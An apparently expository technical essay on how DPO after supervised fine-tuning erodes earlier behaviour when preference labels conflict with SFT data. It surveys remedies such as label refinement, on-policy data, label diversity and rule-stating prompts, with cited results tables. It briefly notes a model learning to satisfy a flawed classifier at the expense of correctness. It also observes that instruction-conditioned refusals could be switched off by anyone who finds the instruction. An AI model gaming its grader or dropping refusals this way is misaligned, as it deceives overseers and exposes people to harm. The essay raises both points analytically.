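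The result would affect how a developer repairs the damage. If DPO has only suppressed the behaviour, a clearer cue in the prompt or a short round of training on corrected data may bring it back, without the full SFT dataset. Correcting the preference labels stops DPO from training the model against the old answers, but the model may still need some examples before it gives them again. If the behaviour is gone, corrected preference pairs can't restore facts or skills that they don't contain. The developer would have to retrain on the original SFT data, or rerun DPO with better labels from a saved copy of the SFT model.

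When developers want the later rule to replace the earlier one, suppression is worse than erasure, because a model that has only stopped applying an outdated or harmful rule may apply it again after a reworded prompt or a little further training.

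## Would making the two datasets consistent prevent the forgetting?

Preventing a label conflict would be better than repairing its effects, and making the two datasets consistent is the obvious way to prevent it. The datasets can be consistent in their labelling rule, their prompts and the source of their answers, and each kind of consistency addresses different causes of forgetting.

A shared rule would remove the conflict between labels. If both groups of labellers had followed the instruction "be brief and give the fact", nobody would have preferred the warm answer about freezing rice. But DPO could still make the chosen response less likely. In an example from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), SFT reaches its lowest loss only when the model always gives the chosen response, but DPO can reach its lowest loss when the model gives the chosen response 20% of the time, never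 gives the rejected one, and gives an answer outside the pair 80% of the time.

Using the same prompts in both datasets makes conflicts easier to find and extends DPO's pull towards the reference model to the SFT prompts. But if the datasets follow different rules, sharing prompts probably makes forgetting worse, because the preference pairs then contradict the SFT answers directly instead of affecting them through similar prompts.

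Matching the source means using on-policy data, or at least responses close to what the model would write. This should reduce squeezing but can worsen displacement. It doesn't correct the rule raters apply, because raters who like warmth will still choose the warmest answer available.

No published experiment seems to have varied the three kinds of consistency separately and measured how much SFT behaviour remains after DPO, although researchers have tested some of the three for other purposes.

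### When the labels agree but are often wrong

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when both datasets are unreliable. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half of the training prompts, then used it to write SFT answers for the other half. They fine-tuned a larger model on these answers, then ran several rounds of DPO on pairs of its own responses to the same prompts. A classifier built on the same small model judged each pair. The two datasets therefore shared their prompts, had similar sources and were labelled to much the same imperfect standard.

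The tasks were GSM8K, BIRD (writing database queries) and SaferPaca, which mixes general instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse. The models had 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. In all four combinations of task and model, DPO improved little on SFT or made the model worse. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one.

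| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on pairs that include the SFT answers | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

cDPO is a variant that assumes a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Ye and colleagues think it helped so little because the errors were systematic, whereas methods of this kind assume random ones.

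They attribute DPO's failure to problems at both small and large $\beta$. When $\beta$ was small, the model learned to satisfy the classifier, but its outputs became less correct. When $\beta$ was large, the model stayed too close to the SFT model to unlearn the mistakes it had learned during SFT.

DPO did improve the model when the researchers labelled the preference pairs by comparing its responses with the correct answers instead of using the classifier. This worked even after SFT on the faulty answers. In that run, the preference labels helped because they contradicted some of what SFT had taught. Relabelling the pairs to agree with the faulty answers would have removed the benefit, so developers should decide which dataset is right before making them consistent.

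### Iterative label refinement

The method in the last row of the table, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to correct the SFT data instead of training on them. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the SFT dataset in half and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it hasn't seen. On its own half, it would probably repeat the mistakes in its training data.
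3. Ask a rater to compare each new answer with the existing SFT answer.
4. Replace the existing answer where the rater prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round, giving priority to the most confident judgements.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised dataset.

The dataset improves only if the replacements fix more answers than they spoil. Let $u$ be the share of prompts where only the new answer is right, $v$ the share where only the old one is right, and $a$ how often the rater picks the right answer in those cases. Ignoring the 15% limit, a round changes the dataset's accuracy by

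$$a\,u - (1-a)\,v.$$

With $u = 0.26$, $v = 0.21$ and $a = 0.6$, accuracy rises by 7.2 percentage points. If the new answers are worse than the old ones, with $u = 0.15$ and $v = 0.25$, the same rater lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point. Ye and colleagues write that accuracy will rise as long as the rater chooses correctly more than half the time, but this is guaranteed only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old. When they replaced answers without consulting a rater, performance fell on every task.

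When people supplied the labels, ILR also improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more than DPO did after two rounds. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each answer and 30 seconds to a minute on each judgement. One original answer described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps. A rater replaced it with the model's correct explanation. Raters tended to choose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so the gains may shrink with repetition.

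ILR has no preference stage, so nothing later trains the model against its SFT answers. But ILR doesn't protect the original SFT rule. If the raters like warmth, it will gradually replace the brief answers in the SFT dataset with warm ones. Ye and colleagues tested only the kinds of task they trained on, so their results don't show whether ILR preserves other abilities.

### Answers from the model or from someone else

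In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the labelling rule fixed and varied the source of the answers. They wanted chat models to answer factual questions in Chinese more accurately. For each question, they sampled eight responses from the model, checked them against a standard answer and paired correct responses with incorrect ones for training. They then repeated the training with answers from other sources, including correct and incorrect answers that GPT-4 wrote. The table shows the results for Baichuan1-Chat, which had 48.2% accuracy on the factual questions before training. The last column shows the change in the model's average score over six benchmarks, including the factual questions.

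| Method | Chosen or target answers | Rejected answers | Factual accuracy | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Model's own | None | 51.3% | +1.3 |
| SFT | GPT-4's | None | 55.9% | −10.2 |
| DPO | Model's own | Model's own | 58.3% | +5.0 |
| DPO | GPT-4's | GPT-4's | 49.1% | −1.4 |
| DPO | GPT-4's | Model's own | 5.4% | −21.6 |

SFT on GPT-4's answers taught the model facts but damaged its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the style of those answers, which were much shorter than the model's own.

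The worst result came from training the model to prefer GPT-4's correct answers over its own incorrect ones, although every label was meant to reward accuracy. The two responses in these pairs also differed in style, so the model could lower the loss by avoiding its own style without learning any facts. Mixing sources within a pair seems to do more harm than using another model's answers throughout. When the researchers trained a Qwen model with DPO on pairs written entirely by Baichuan, its average score still rose by 0.5 points, compared with 2.2 for pairs it had written itself.

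On-policy data can still cause forgetting if the labels are based on the wrong criterion. For *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with DPO on its own responses to questions about diagrams, charts and other images. When they selected the pairs by outcome alone, the model's average on three tests fell from 81.1 to 75.8. When they instead selected pairs by grading responses against a checklist written for each question, the average rose from 81.1 to 82.7. The two sets of pairs may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty, but the model, its training settings and the source of the responses were the same.

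Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that the data's source matters, in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, although they didn't test DPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on new maths problems, using either reinforcement learning or SFT on one of three datasets. The table compares its score on those problems with its scores on two older maths tests and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

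| Training | New problems | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 90.2 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| SFT on bare answers | 30.3 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 45.0 | 85.8 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| SFT on the reinforcement-trained model's reasoning | 53.4 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

SFT caused almost no forgetting when the reasoning came from a version of the same model. This reasoning had a lower perplexity than GPT-4o's, meaning that the original model assigned its tokens higher probability on average. The paper uses a symmetry to explain why this would reduce forgetting. To a first approximation, a small training step on text A changes the log-probability of text B by as much as an equal step on B would change that of A. If learning the old material made a passage of reasoning more likely, training on that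 passage should therefore make the old material more likely too. The argument covers only a single small step, and a passage can be likely for reasons unrelated to the knowledge at risk.

The source of the training data doesn't account for all of the difference. In a companion experiment, the researchers taught models to solve picture puzzles and then tested their ability to locate objects in images. The larger model's score on one of these tests fell from 90.0 to 52.5 after SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning, to 81.4 after SFT on reasoning from the reinforcement-trained model, and to 89.4 after reinforcement learning itself. The smaller model, however, kept slightly more of its document-reading ability after SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning than after SFT on the reinforcement-trained model's. Some of the measured forgetting also came from format, since models trained on bare answers often gave a plain list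 of numbers where the test required labelled coordinates.

A shared labelling rule would not have prevented these losses, because the SFT datasets differed in how they presented the answers, not in what counted as correct. The results suggest that developers should consider the source when building the SFT dataset, before they collect preferences.

### SFT on the chosen responses before DPO

When other people or models wrote the preference data, a developer can bring the model closer to that data by first fine-tuning it on the chosen responses. Yu and colleagues tried this with a dataset built for a different family of models. Running SFT first gave a lower final loss and a higher share of correctly ranked pairs than DPO alone or DPO with an added SFT loss. These results measure how well the model fitted the preference data, not whether it wrote better answers or kept its earlier abilities.

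*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that DPO's results depended heavily on the starting model. After DPO on programming problems, a pretrained Code Llama solved 0.24% of them within five attempts, while a fine-tuned version closer to the preference data solved 12.8%. A similar change of starting model raised the rate of safe answers in another test from 55.4% to 71.8%. With PPO, the corresponding increases were smaller, from 13.8% to 15.1% and from 99.5% to 99.6%. Some of DPO's improvement may come from what the extra SFT taught, such as how to write a complete program.

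Adding SFT to DPO didn't help in *Self-Memory Alignment*. Baichuan's average gain was 5.0 points with DPO alone, 4.0 with SFT before DPO, and 4.1 with the two losses combined. DPO alone gained 3.9 points with about a seventh of the questions, so the comparison of averages depends on how much data each run had. But on the factual questions, both versions with SFT scored below that smaller DPO run.

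The distance between the model and the data probably explains most of this disagreement, though the experiments also differ in model size, subject and measure of success. Baichuan had written its own preference pairs, so they were already close to its usual output and SFT had little to add. In the experiments where SFT helped, the responses came from elsewhere or the model had never learned the task. The task matters too. Yu and colleagues found that adding an SFT loss to DPO usually made results worse, but it helped with counting, where the model tended to give the total before counting. If a model rarely does what its developers want, its own samples contain few good answers to reinforce, and examples from elsewhere become more useful. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the choice as a setting to tune, trying each training method with and without SFT on the chosen responses,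 and with both existing and newly generated pairs.

This extra SFT stage can cause the forgetting it is meant to prevent. If the chosen responses conflict with the original SFT answers, fine-tuning on them overwrites those answers before DPO begins. A model trained on "Great question! Yes, you certainly can" would already have lost much of its brevity. A developer who measured DPO's effect against this new reference model would find little forgetting, because most of it had already happened. The extra stage makes more sense when the chosen responses follow the original rule in wording the model rarely uses.

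### Would consistent preference data teach anything?

If the preference labels agreed with the SFT data in everything, the DPO stage might seem redundant, since the model would already have learned which answers are better. Redundant pairs can also do harm. DPO initially gives them as much weight as any others, so they can cause displacement or squeezing even though the model learns almost nothing from them.

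A model can learn a rule from SFT and still break it, for example by giving short answers that are sometimes wrong. A preference label that corrects such a mistake agrees with that rule. The Baichuan results show that such labels can be useful, evidently because the model learned something from incorrect responses that it didn't learn from additional correct ones. Even SFT on all the correct responses, instead of one per question, raised factual accuracy only to 52.4%, while DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect responses raised it to 58.3%.

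This benefit shrinks as the model improves. If it breaks the rule with probability $e$ on some prompt, the chance that eight independent samples include both a good and a bad response is

$$1 - (1-e)^8 - e^8.$$

The chance is 99% when $e = 0.5$, 57% when $e = 0.1$ and only 8% when $e = 0.01$, so the redundancy objection is largely right once the model has nearly mastered the rule. Developers can drop prompts that produce no mistakes, as Yu and colleagues did with prompts that yielded no valid pair. Keeping those prompts risks the kind of displacement seen in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

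### The cost of relabelling

Relabelling the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, with one judgement per pair, would take 500 to 1,000 hours at the pace of the workers in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Careful labelling would take longer, because Ye and colleagues deliberately rushed the workers to produce unreliable data. ILR also needs more computing power than a single SFT run, because each round trains two models on half the data each and one on all of it, the equivalent of about two full runs.

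On-policy data goes out of date as the model changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes versions of DPO that generate new responses during training, including one that labels them with a reward model. The reward model saves human labour but may follow a different rule from the SFT data. Yu and colleagues' checklists make the rule explicit, and developers can reuse them for other models. The method still requires a lot of grading, because it samples 32 responses to each prompt and grades each response three times.

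Another approach is to turn the written policy into rules that a computer can apply. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) does this for safety data by recording attributes of each case and using a fixed set of rules to turn them into preference labels. A solver checks that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same attributes, and the method lists every combination of attributes that no rule covers. A developer could apply the same rules to the SFT answers and relabel both datasets whenever the policy changed. The labels would still be wrong wherever the recorded attributes were wrong. The paper also describes its evaluation of trained models as exploratory.

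Correcting only the doubtful labels would take less work. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves a label at full weight if it matches the model's prediction and adjusts only those that don't. The researchers tested this method after flipping 10–30% of the labels. Most of the corrections were to flipped labels, and the resulting models won comparisons against models trained with ordinary DPO on clean data.

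Label conflicts are harder to fix than random flips, because a model can contradict a preference label even when the label is right, if SFT taught it a mistake. Changing the label to match the model would then preserve the mistake, whereas HyPO would train the model harder against the mistake. Someone has to read at least a sample of the conflicting pairs to find out which dataset needs correcting.

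## Would more diverse labels prevent the forgetting?

If both answers in a conflicting pair seem good, neither dataset may need correcting. An alternative is to keep the disagreement and give the model more varied labels, which might keep any single rule from overwriting the others. The effect depends on which of at least four things "label diversity" means, because the losses imply different results for each.

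### Four kinds of diversity

A dataset can contain several acceptable answers to the same prompt. If half the SFT targets for the question about freezing rice are brief and half are warm, SFT teaches the model to use each style half the time. As with joint training on conflicting labels, this is harmless for the rice question but harmful when the targets disagree about whether to refuse a request.

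Several raters can also judge the same pair. If they split evenly, the reference model already minimises the DPO loss on that pair, as the split-rater formula showed. The model therefore learns nothing from these contradictory labels in DPO, whereas in SFT it would learn both answers. At the start of DPO, the average gradient on a pair is proportional to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response, so a 55–45 split produces a tenth of the gradient of a unanimous vote. Keeping every vote therefore gives the SFT behaviour some protection, which is lost if a majority label makes the 55–45 split count as unanimous.

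A third possibility is that one dataset contains several labelling rules. If half the raters reward brevity and half reward warmth, their votes cancel on pairs where the rules disagree and add up where they agree, for example when one answer is false. The model learns what the rules have in common. This works only if raters with different rules label the same prompts. If the raters who like warmth label all the questions about cooking, there are no opposing votes on those questions to cancel theirs.

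Finally, the rejected responses can be more varied. In the formula from Pan and colleagues, DPO divides an answer's frequency among chosen responses by its frequency among rejected ones, raises this ratio to the power $1/\beta$, and multiplies the answer's probability by the result. Suppose the brief answer makes up 10% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. Before rescaling, DPO multiplies its probability by a quarter with $\beta = 1$ and by about one millionth with $\beta = 0.1$. If more varied rejected responses reduce the brief answer's share of them to 10%, the ratio becomes one and DPO no longer directly lowers its probability. This protects the SFT target only by reducing the number of labels that conflict with it.

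### Training on the rejected responses first

Ren and Sutherland tested a procedure they call "extend", which adds variety to the SFT data. The model trains on both the chosen and the rejected responses during SFT, instead of only the chosen ones. The DPO stage, including its preference labels, stays the same. Ren (2025) discusses the procedure's risks at more length in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.

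The extra SFT is meant to weaken the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to whatever output is already most likely. It makes the rejected response likely before DPO pushes it down. The table shows one such push on the rejected token, using a step size of 1 and invented starting probabilities for four possible next tokens.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
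|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, before the push | 80% | 2% | 12% | 6% |
| Ordinary SFT, after the push | 90% | 0.4% | 7% | 3% |
| Extend, before the push | 45% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Extend, after the push | 65% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

After ordinary SFT, the alternatives lose almost half their probability, although no label opposed them. With extend, they hardly change.

Ren and Sutherland started from Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small pretrained model, and used 5,000 random examples from HH-RLHF. They ran two passes of SFT, including the rejected responses for one model but not the other, and then ran identical DPO on both. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the models' answers to 1,000 test prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the extend model.

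| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extend model started slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers, and ended up better. With this many comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about 3 points, so Claude's 51.5% is effectively a tie. The judges' win rates all favour the extend model, but by different amounts. The comparison left out degenerate answers, such as endless repetition. Since the extend model seemed to produce fewer of these, the win rates may understate its advantage.

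A win rate doesn't measure forgetting, but Ren and Sutherland also tracked log-probabilities. During DPO, the probabilities of the chosen responses and most other texts fell more slowly in the extend model. The chosen responses were also SFT targets, so by this measure the model kept more of what SFT had taught it. The experiment didn't test unrelated abilities such as maths.

The drawback is that SFT first teaches answers that DPO then has to remove. In the invented example, the chosen token starts out 40 times as likely as the rejected one after ordinary SFT, but only 1.1 times as likely with extend. If DPO then raises the margin by 3 in both cases, the ratios become about 800 to 1 and 23 to 1. DPO measures change from the reference model, so it doesn't compensate for the extend model's worse start. Ren considers extend generally safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse than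 the chosen one, but warns against it when the rejected response contains sensitive or inappropriate material.

Extend also does little to resolve label conflict. If the rejected response is the original SFT target, it already has high probability, so squeezing is weak even without Extend. Adding the chosen response to the SFT data just moves the contradiction into SFT, where the model learns both answers before DPO removes the original one.

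### Keeping the fine-tuned model's answers varied

As a safer alternative, Ren suggests fine-tuning on a diverse set of valid answers before DPO. The model would then spread its probability fairly evenly over many answers, probably including the rejected response. Ren doesn't test this idea on a language model.

A toy experiment in the thesis supports the reasoning. A small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens was trained on random sequences to predict each token from the one before it. Its predictions became flatter when training only raised the probability of its targets, and more peaked when training raised the probability of some sequences and lowered that of others equally strongly. The increases were spread over many different tokens, while each decrease moved probability towards whichever token was already most probable.

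*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the data and changes the SFT loss. The ordinary loss lowers the probability of every token except the target, including sensible alternatives, so training on "I like coffee" also makes "I like tea" less likely. This continues until the target has all the probability, because the loss can keep falling until then.

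The simplest version of their method, GEM, moves score to the target only from the model's most likely token, and stops once the target is the most likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the third is the target. Ordinary SFT would eventually give the target 100%, whereas this version of GEM, in small steps, would stop at about 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, with the target just ahead. The full method uses a smoother rule that can take score from several tokens at once.

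Li and colleagues report that GEM reduced the alignment tax by 83% compared with ordinary SFT. They also found that it raised a Llama model's scores by 5 points in chat and 8 in programming when the model could generate several answers to choose from. But the forgetting they measured is the loss of pretrained knowledge during SFT. A model that only slightly prefers the SFT target should suffer less squeezing in DPO, but its SFT behaviour is also less established, and a weaker preference label could overturn it.

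Variety alone isn't enough to prevent the forgetting. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the narrowing to small, curated datasets, which lead models to overfit the dominant patterns and neglect rarer ones. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested rewarding the model for spreading its probability more widely. Predictions became more varied, but the model solved no more problems when given 32 attempts at each. SFT provides no way to check whether the added variety leads to valid reasoning or only to noise. The paper's own method adds variety only at tokens where the model is already uncertain.

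### Better chosen responses or more varied rejected ones

Pan and colleagues tested how much the rejected responses matter, starting from a Llama model that had been through SFT only. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. On UltraFeedback prompts, they first kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. They then kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved from second-worst to best.

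Each of these runs took all its rejected responses from one quality level, so the experiment tested the effect of their quality, not their variety. The closest test of variety was a run in which 10% of the data came from the model itself, though this also changed the source of the responses. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

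The quality of the chosen responses also affected forgetting. The SFT model scored 74.3 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. After DPO on prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, the score fell to 72.3 when the chosen responses were the best ones and to 66.5 when they were the second-worst. On UltraFeedback prompts, the score rose in both cases, so poor chosen responses don't always cause a loss.

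What if the rejected responses were as varied as possible? A developer could keep the chosen responses fixed and sample new rejected ones from the model throughout training. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small $\beta$, this is roughly the same as SFT on the chosen responses with a pull towards the reference model. The reason is that a model's own samples satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

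Because the probabilities must sum to one, pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no overall effect, which leaves only the push towards the chosen responses.

Their experiments fit the theory. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO gave a win rate of 37.6% and an IFEval score of 74.5, compared with 35.8% and 74.1 for further SFT on the same chosen responses. So if the chosen responses follow a different rule from the original SFT data, the second stage will overwrite the earlier behaviour much as another round of SFT would, even if the rejected responses are varied.

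### Ties and differences in strength

In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) propose a method called diverse preference learning. The labels are diverse mostly in how strongly they favour one response, rather than in whether raters disagree. GPT-4 gave both responses about the same score in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs, but ordinary preference training treats those pairs as if one response were clearly better.

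DPL has no reference model. Its loss combines SFT on the chosen response, a comparison of the two responses, and a term that makes the rejected response less likely. The weight on each term depends on the two scores, which run from 1 to 10:

- If one response scores at least 7 and the other below 4, the method uses all three terms.
- If both score at least 7, it uses only SFT on the chosen response.
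- If both score below 4, it only pushes down the rejected response.

If the brief and warm answers about rice both scored 8, DPL would teach the model the warm answer. The brief answer would lose some probability as a result, but no term in the loss would keep pushing it down. The rule for two bad answers also helps by stopping the model from learning to imitate a bad answer just because the alternative was worse.

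Nath and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model and had GPT-4o rate the answers from all the methods together. On UltraFeedback prompts, the better of two DPL versions came first 21.3% of the time, compared with 17.1% for KTO, which trains on responses individually labelled as good or bad, and 9.4% for SFT alone. Leaving tied pairs out of training lowered this version's win rates against the other methods by 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points, as judged by a reward model. This suggests the tied pairs contained something useful, though leaving them out also meant training on less data. The study didn't compare DPL with ordinary DPO or check whether models kept their earlier behaviour.

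### Disagreement between raters

Developers need each rater's score to use real disagreement, but many datasets don't include these scores. An average score of 3 could come from five raters who all gave a 3, or from scores of 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2 was first released with only average scores and that the individual scores were added later, and it urges other projects to release theirs too.

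Even when the votes are available, someone has to decide how to use them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) built five DPO datasets from the same ratings by resolving disagreements in different ways. One used the majority's label, while another kept only examples on which all raters agreed. Using majority labels trains the model against SFT behaviour that a large minority liked. Keeping only unanimous examples avoids this, but the model then learns nothing from the contested ones.

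*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is. On MultiPref, which has 227 human annotators, adding these estimates to DPO raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. This is a sensible way to handle careless raters, but a careful rater who follows an unpopular rule would probably look unreliable too. If the SFT data followed that same rule, the method would give less weight to the votes that preserve the earlier behaviour.

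In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn several reward functions instead of one. If 70% of annotators prefer the brief answer, about 70% of the reward functions should score it higher. The method doesn't require records of who cast which vote. Each reward function leads to its own model, which avoids averaging incompatible rules. A developer still has to choose which model answers a given user.

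*MixDPO* (2026) keeps a single model and replaces DPO's fixed $\beta$ with a learned distribution, because some preferences are stronger than others. The paper presents this as a way to respect conflicting judgements without including in the model's input which group each judgement came from. This may soften the effect of weak labels, but it provides no information about whether a particular user wants a brief answer or a warm one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly criticises methods designed for diversity, because they can still choose one target when several answers are acceptable.

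### Stating the rule in the prompt

Two labels stop contradicting each other when the prompt states which rule applies. "Answer briefly. Can I freeze cooked rice?" and "Answer warmly. Can I freeze cooked rice?" are different prompts, so a model can give the brief answer to one and the warm answer to the other. The average SFT loss on the two targets can then approach zero, whereas without the instructions it can't fall below 0.69, its value when the model gives each answer half the time. In DPO, votes for brevity and votes for warmth no longer cancel out, because they belong to different prompts.

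Whether adding different instructions to the prompts prevents forgetting depends on how well the model distinguishes the resulting prompts. Suppose SFT raises the log-odds of a brief answer from 0 to 3 under an instruction to be brief, giving it a probability of 95%. DPO then lowers the log-odds by 3 under an instruction to be warm. If the model treats the two prompts as 90% similar, the log-odds under the brevity instruction also fall by 2.7, and the brief answer's probability drops to 57%. At 30% similarity, it would still be 89%. A few added words may not make two prompts very different to the model, so the preference data should include pairs for both instructions to give each rule some support during DPO.

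Some indirect evidence supports this approach. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that changing the prompt can bring back abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed, so models can keep more than one behaviour and switch between them. Lu and colleagues reduced needless refusals by making harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes more distinct inside the model. Ren suggests, but doesn't test, that more explicit prompts could reduce interference between training examples, for instance by stating whether a question concerns executable code or casual discussion. None of this work shows that stating a labelling rule preserves SFT behaviour through DPO.

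The approach fails when users don't state a rule, and most people asking about rice won't. The model may then follow the rule it learned last. Developers can include prompts without instructions in both datasets, but the answers to those prompts have to follow one default rule, so developers still have to settle the original disagreement for the most common case.

It also requires knowing which rule each label followed. Developers could infer the rules from patterns in the votes, but mistakes would bring some of the contradiction back. If 10% of the SFT targets marked "brief" were actually warm, the model would learn to give warm answers to 10% of requests for brevity.

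Some rules shouldn't depend on the instruction. If a model refuses dangerous requests under one instruction and answers them under another, anyone who finds the second instruction can switch the refusals off. Instructions also can't reconcile labels that disagree about facts. If frozen rice keeps for a month according to one dataset and ten years according to another, marking each answer with its dataset's name would only teach the model to repeat the error when given that name.
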